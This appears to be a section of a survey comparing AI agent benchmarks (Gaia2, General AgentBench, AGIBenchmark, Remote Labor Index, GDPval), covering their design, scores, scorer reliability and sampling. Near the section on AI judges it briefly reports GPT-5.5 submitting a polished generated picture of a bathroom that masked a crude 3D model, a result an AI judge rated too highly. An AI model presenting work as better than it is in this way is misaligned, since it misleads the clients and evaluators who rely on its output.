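In most benchmarks, nothing changes until the agent acts. Meta's successor to GAIA, described in *Gaia2* (2026), simulates a set of consumer apps in which events happen whether or not the agent acts. Agents face deadlines, ambiguous requests and irrelevant events, and sometimes have to work with other agents.

If a benchmark's world keeps running while the agent thinks, it can test whether the agent acts quickly enough, which is impossible in a paused world. For example, while an agent booking a train compares connections, another passenger may take the last seat. An agent that thinks for ten minutes before every action might choose better trains but lose more seats. However, if the clock runs while the model is computing, a slow server can lower the score of a good agent.

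*ARE* (2025), which describes the platform that Gaia2 runs on, reports 800 scenarios plus 320 variants of a subset of them, or 1,120 in total. The variants repeat existing problems under new conditions, so the total overstates the number of distinct problems. In some scenarios, other agents replace apps such as Shopping or Email, and the tested agent must ask them for information that it would normally get with a direct call.

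Gaia2 also checks each action that changes the simulated environment. This can catch an agent that books the right ticket but cancels someone else's, which checking only the new booking would miss. But the designers have to anticipate every acceptable set of changes, or the scorer may reject a good solution.

Gaia2 is weaker on diversity and on held-out environments. Its scenarios share one consumer environment, so its scores give little information about how performance varies between environments. Its makers also offer it as a training environment, and if an agent trained there scored high on new scenarios, that would mostly show skill at new tasks in familiar apps. A changing world is also hard to move to another platform, as the faulty version of Gaia2 in Harbor showed.

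### One pool of tools for every task

In most benchmarks, the available tools reveal the kind of task. An agent that sees only a command line can guess that it has to write code. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) removed this clue in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. Their General AgentBench has 496 tasks from seven public benchmarks in four domains: web search, coding, reasoning over long documents, and tool use. Every agent sees the tools from all seven benchmarks at once. A central program sends each call to the right system, and irrelevant tools still work, so an agent repairing software can waste time searching the web.

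Li and colleagues ran ten models three times in this setting and three times with only the usual tools for each task. All ten averaged lower with the shared pool, by 7% to 31% in relative terms. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Usual tools | Shared pool | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 47.1 | −23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4 | 45.0 | −7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9 | 37.0 | −10% |
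| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4 | 32.4 | −27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 30.5 | −31% |

Which model comes first depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. The averages in the table match an equal weighting of the four domains, which puts GPT-5 first. If each of the seven benchmarks counts equally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wins by 48.0 to 45.9. The paper's text also describes Sonnet as the strongest overall, although its table of averages ranks GPT-5 first.

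The larger pool sometimes helped. Sonnet's score on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, rose from 16% to 23%. In one search task, an agent with ordinary web search took six turns to find a superficial description of an AI model. An agent with the shared pool found a tool for searching a library of AI models and retrieved the full details directly.

It is less clear why scores usually fell. The extra tools could distract an agent, or their descriptions could give it too much to read. Li and colleagues found that about 40% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's calls in customer-service tasks went to tools from other domains, compared with about 5% in software repair. Shortening the tool list from 42,000 to 24,000 tokens (short pieces of text) raised its score on tool-use tasks only from 34.8% to 35.5%, so length is unlikely to explain the fall on those tasks. Length may matter more for long documents.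 Gemini 2.5 Pro's steepest fall, from 61% to 24%, was on mathematical questions about long documents, which come with no tools of their own, so it could have ignored every tool it was given.

All the models date from 2025, so newer ones may perform better. But the comparison shows that a score from a single-domain benchmark can overstate how well an agent would perform as a general assistant, even on the same tasks.

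### Longer runs and repeated attempts

Li and colleagues also tested whether more computing would improve scores. They ran five models with increasing token limits, telling agents to continue whenever they tried to finish early. On search tasks, Qwen3-235B rose from 5% at 64,000 tokens to 20% at 112,000, then fell to 18% at 128,000. On tool-use tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 49% to 30% between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Agents often failed tasks in long runs that they had solved in shorter ones. Feedback from GPT-5 raised scores, but they still levelled off or fell as the limit increased.

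The paper calls this a scaling plateau, defined as the point after which no further increase brings a statistically significant gain. That doesn't prove the gains stop, because the main example used only 189 search tasks with one run each and could easily miss a real gain of 3 or 4 percentage points. Forcing an agent to continue after it thinks it has finished is also different from giving more time to an agent that needs it.

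Repeated attempts helped more, but only if the successful ones could be identified. With four attempts instead of one, the share of tasks with at least one success rose by about half on average. Qwen3-235B solved 22% of coding tasks on the first attempt and 40% at least once in four attempts. When it had to compare its own attempts in pairs and submit the winner, it solved only 30%. Using GPT-5 as the judge generally worked no better.

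### Corrections and unclear replies

AGIBenchmark, which Zhu and colleagues published in November 2026, gives up realism for control. It has 24 original tasks with fictional people and companies, three in each of eight groups: travel, personal affairs, everyday inquiries, customer service, finance, office documents, software and data analysis. Fifteen open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, ran in the same harness. Each model had 72 episodes, for a total of 1,080:

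- 24 with full information from the start
- 24 in which a correction arrived partway through
- 24 in which the first attempt at an important action got an unclear reply

With full information, Gemma 4 31B and a coding version of Qwen 3.6 27B each completed 22 tasks, while three models completed none. For one of those three, Nemotron 3 Nano, the result is weak evidence about ability, because 60 of its 72 episodes ended with a tool call in a format that the server software couldn't read.

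The corrections turned 52 of the 129 original successes (40%) into failures and only 20 failures into successes. Three tasks accounted for 19 of the new failures and none of the new successes, while the three software tasks had seven new successes and one new failure. Chance explains some of this variation, but the clustering suggests that a model's ability to handle corrections depends heavily on the task.

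The unclear replies are the most original part of the suite. Suppose the railway agent tries to book a seat and the system replies only that the request is "processing". The booking has gone through in one hidden version of the task but not in the other, and the reply is the same in both. An agent that books again without checking may buy two tickets, and one that stops may leave the passenger with none. An agent can handle both versions by looking up the passenger's bookings.

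On the 12 tasks of this kind, models succeeded in 70 of 180 episodes when the reply was clear. When the reply was unclear, they succeeded in 67 of 180 episodes if the action had taken effect, but in only 14 of 180 if it hadn't. Agents received the unclear reply in 310 episodes. In 235 of these, they neither successfully checked the result nor successfully tried again, and in 214 of those 235 they submitted their work. A benchmark that used unclear replies only when the action had taken effect would have made them look almost harmless.

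Zhu and colleagues checked their scorers with unusual care. They confirmed that a reference solution passed every task, that an idle agent failed, and that 147 deliberately wrong solutions failed for the intended reasons. A second scoring program later matched every verdict on whether an agent had reached its goal. However, the AI assistant that wrote the second program had also helped with the first, so both could contain the same misunderstanding of a task.

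The main weakness is the small sample. The suite has only one version of each task, so a single task changes the total score by about 4 percentage points. No repeats were planned, but 11 episodes ran twice by accident. The three pairs run on the same machine were identical, but all eight pairs run on machines with different graphics drivers diverged, and in five of them the score or the delivery of the correction changed. The suite included no closed frontier models. Since a model with 27 billion parameters completed 22 of the 24 basic tasks, those tasks would probably do little to separate the leading models. The unclear replies might still separate them, since Gemma 4 31B completed 11 of the 12 relevant tasks with clear replies but succeeded in only 12 of 24 episodes with unclear ones.

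### Projects that clients paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 real projects and has people judge the results. Each project has a brief, input files and a professional's finished work. Examples include an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and floor plans for an apartment. The professionals took a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

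They selected the projects in four steps:

1. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers.
2. They removed categories that didn't suit a standard test, which left about 45.
3. They advertised in the remaining categories and bought samples of past work from freelancers, for an average of $41 each. With 358 freelancers, this produced 550 projects.
4. They removed unsuitable projects, cleaned the rest, and added some unusual work found elsewhere with its makers' permission.

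The final projects cover 23 categories. The second step excluded work that requires a team, conversations with the client or access to the client's live systems. It also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that judges couldn't view in a web browser, such as desktop and mobile apps. Privacy concerns ruled out most legal work.

By contrast, the index excluded content writing because AI could already do much of it, which makes the score lower than it would be for the whole market. Suppose writing makes up 10% of projects and agents can do 80% of it. Including it would raise a score of 2.5% to about 10%, but a score of 41.3% only to about 45%. The omission therefore mattered most when the index first appeared and its low scores attracted attention.

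Bookkeeping and virtual assistance met the rules, but the final set has no projects from either. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the index as mainly a test of multimedia work, which is more accurate than its name.

Three people judge each result by asking whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's work, and the majority decides. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because nearly everything failed. Two judges who each passed 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The audits are better evidence: Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass, and two of them also reviewed a random sample of 50 projects and found no work that the judges had wrongly failed.

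### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 of the total of about $144,000, or 1.2%. The other main entries succeeded on two to five projects, too few to rank them reliably, so judges also compared agents' work in pairs, which provided information even when both agents had failed.

Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%. With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.2's score is roughly 35% to 48%, so its lead is clear.

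Part of the early rise came from better conditions. In 2025 agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, and the computer-use harness stopped after an hour by default. For the Fable 5 test, agents had up to 24 hours, a budget of $50 to $150 per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety says this review helped agents use a larger budget to produce better work, whereas Li and colleagues found that longer runs often brought no improvement.

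However, better conditions are unlikely to explain most of the rise. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software than the first agents but scored only about 4%.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent's threshold to match people's verdicts on older models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while people gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but a judge who opened the 3D file would see that the model the picture was supposed to show was crude. The AI judge ranked models well (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it could help to compare them, but not to estimate how much paid work they can do.

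Agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, so a time horizon like METR's would not summarise these results well.

### Realism against control

AGIBenchmark and the Remote Labor Index have nearly opposite strengths. In AGIBenchmark, Zhu and colleagues could change one reply, hold everything else fixed and see the effect, which isn't possible with the old freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But an agent can pass AGIBenchmark by meeting the conditions of an invented task, while a pass on the Remote Labor Index means that a client would probably have accepted the work.

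Even the Remote Labor Index is more orderly than most jobs. The brief contains everything necessary, and the agent cannot ask the client a question or respond to feedback. Brand and Burnham find the same limitation in GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks that experts wrote for 44 occupations, and APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law. APEX-Agents includes files from unrelated projects, which makes its tasks somewhat messier, but in all three benchmarks an agent gets one request and delivers one set of results. Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would mean people delegate more tasks and spend more time checking them, but would not show that agents can take over whole jobs. That seems right, because none of the three tests whether an agent can find out what a client wants.

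Realism can also make results harder to repeat. More than half of GDPval's tasks depend on the live web. About 5% are set at a time that has now passed, so an agent may be able to look up what happened. One such task is to forecast an energy market in early 2025.

### Breadth against depth

Long tasks are expensive to collect and judge, so suites that use them have few of each kind. The Remote Labor Index has about ten projects per category, so an agent with a true success rate of 40% in one category could easily score anywhere from 10% to 70%. The index is much better at measuring overall progress than at showing which kinds of work an agent can do. AGIBenchmark has the same problem, with only three tasks per group. Gaia2 has far more scenarios, but they all take place in a single environment.

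Depth still matters because short tasks can miss large differences between agents. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% and Opus 5.5 scores 87.2% on part of OSWorld 2.1, which tests how well agents operate a computer. On the Remote Labor Index, they are 20 points apart. To finish a project to a professional standard, an agent evidently needs more than the ability to use the software.

### Which work do the suites represent?

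The Remote Labor Index comes closest to stating what it samples from. It names the marketplace, lists the categories and explains the exclusions. But it doesn't weight categories by how many jobs they contain. Mazeika and colleagues compare their mix of projects with Upwork's by counting each Upwork category once, and acknowledge that the actual jobs on Upwork include more software work.

GDPval also specifies the population of work it samples from. It covers occupations with a lot of digital work in the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. It has 30 tasks for each occupation, so an occupation with two million workers counts as much as one with 50,000. AGIBenchmark gives its eight groups of tasks equal weight, but the groups are its own and it claims to measure only those 24 tasks. General AgentBench reports how many tasks it took from each source, but those sources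 were not samples of people's work.

Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of 240 mostly visual and audio projects to a professional standard. This is reasonable evidence about similar, well-specified projects, but it is not the share of all remote work the model can do. Estimating the share for the whole freelance market would require adding the missing categories and weighting each category by its number of jobs.

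### Comparison of the suites

In the table, suites that count passes get "partly" for a common scale because pass rates run from 0 to 100% but don't show how well a person would have done. The Remote Labor Index gets "yes" on that criterion because judges compare every result with a professional's. It gets "partly" for valid scoring because judges usually spend less than 20 minutes on work that took a professional many hours. AGIBenchmark gets "partly" for held-out environments because its tasks were new when the models attempted them, but their specifications are now public. Its full code is available only on request, which limits repeatability.

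| Criterion | AgentBench | GAIA | Gaia2 | General AgentBench | AGIBenchmark | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Held-out environments | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Diversity | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common scale | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Adaptive difficulty | No | No | No | No | No | No |
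| Neutral interface | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Valid scoring | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Repeatability | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
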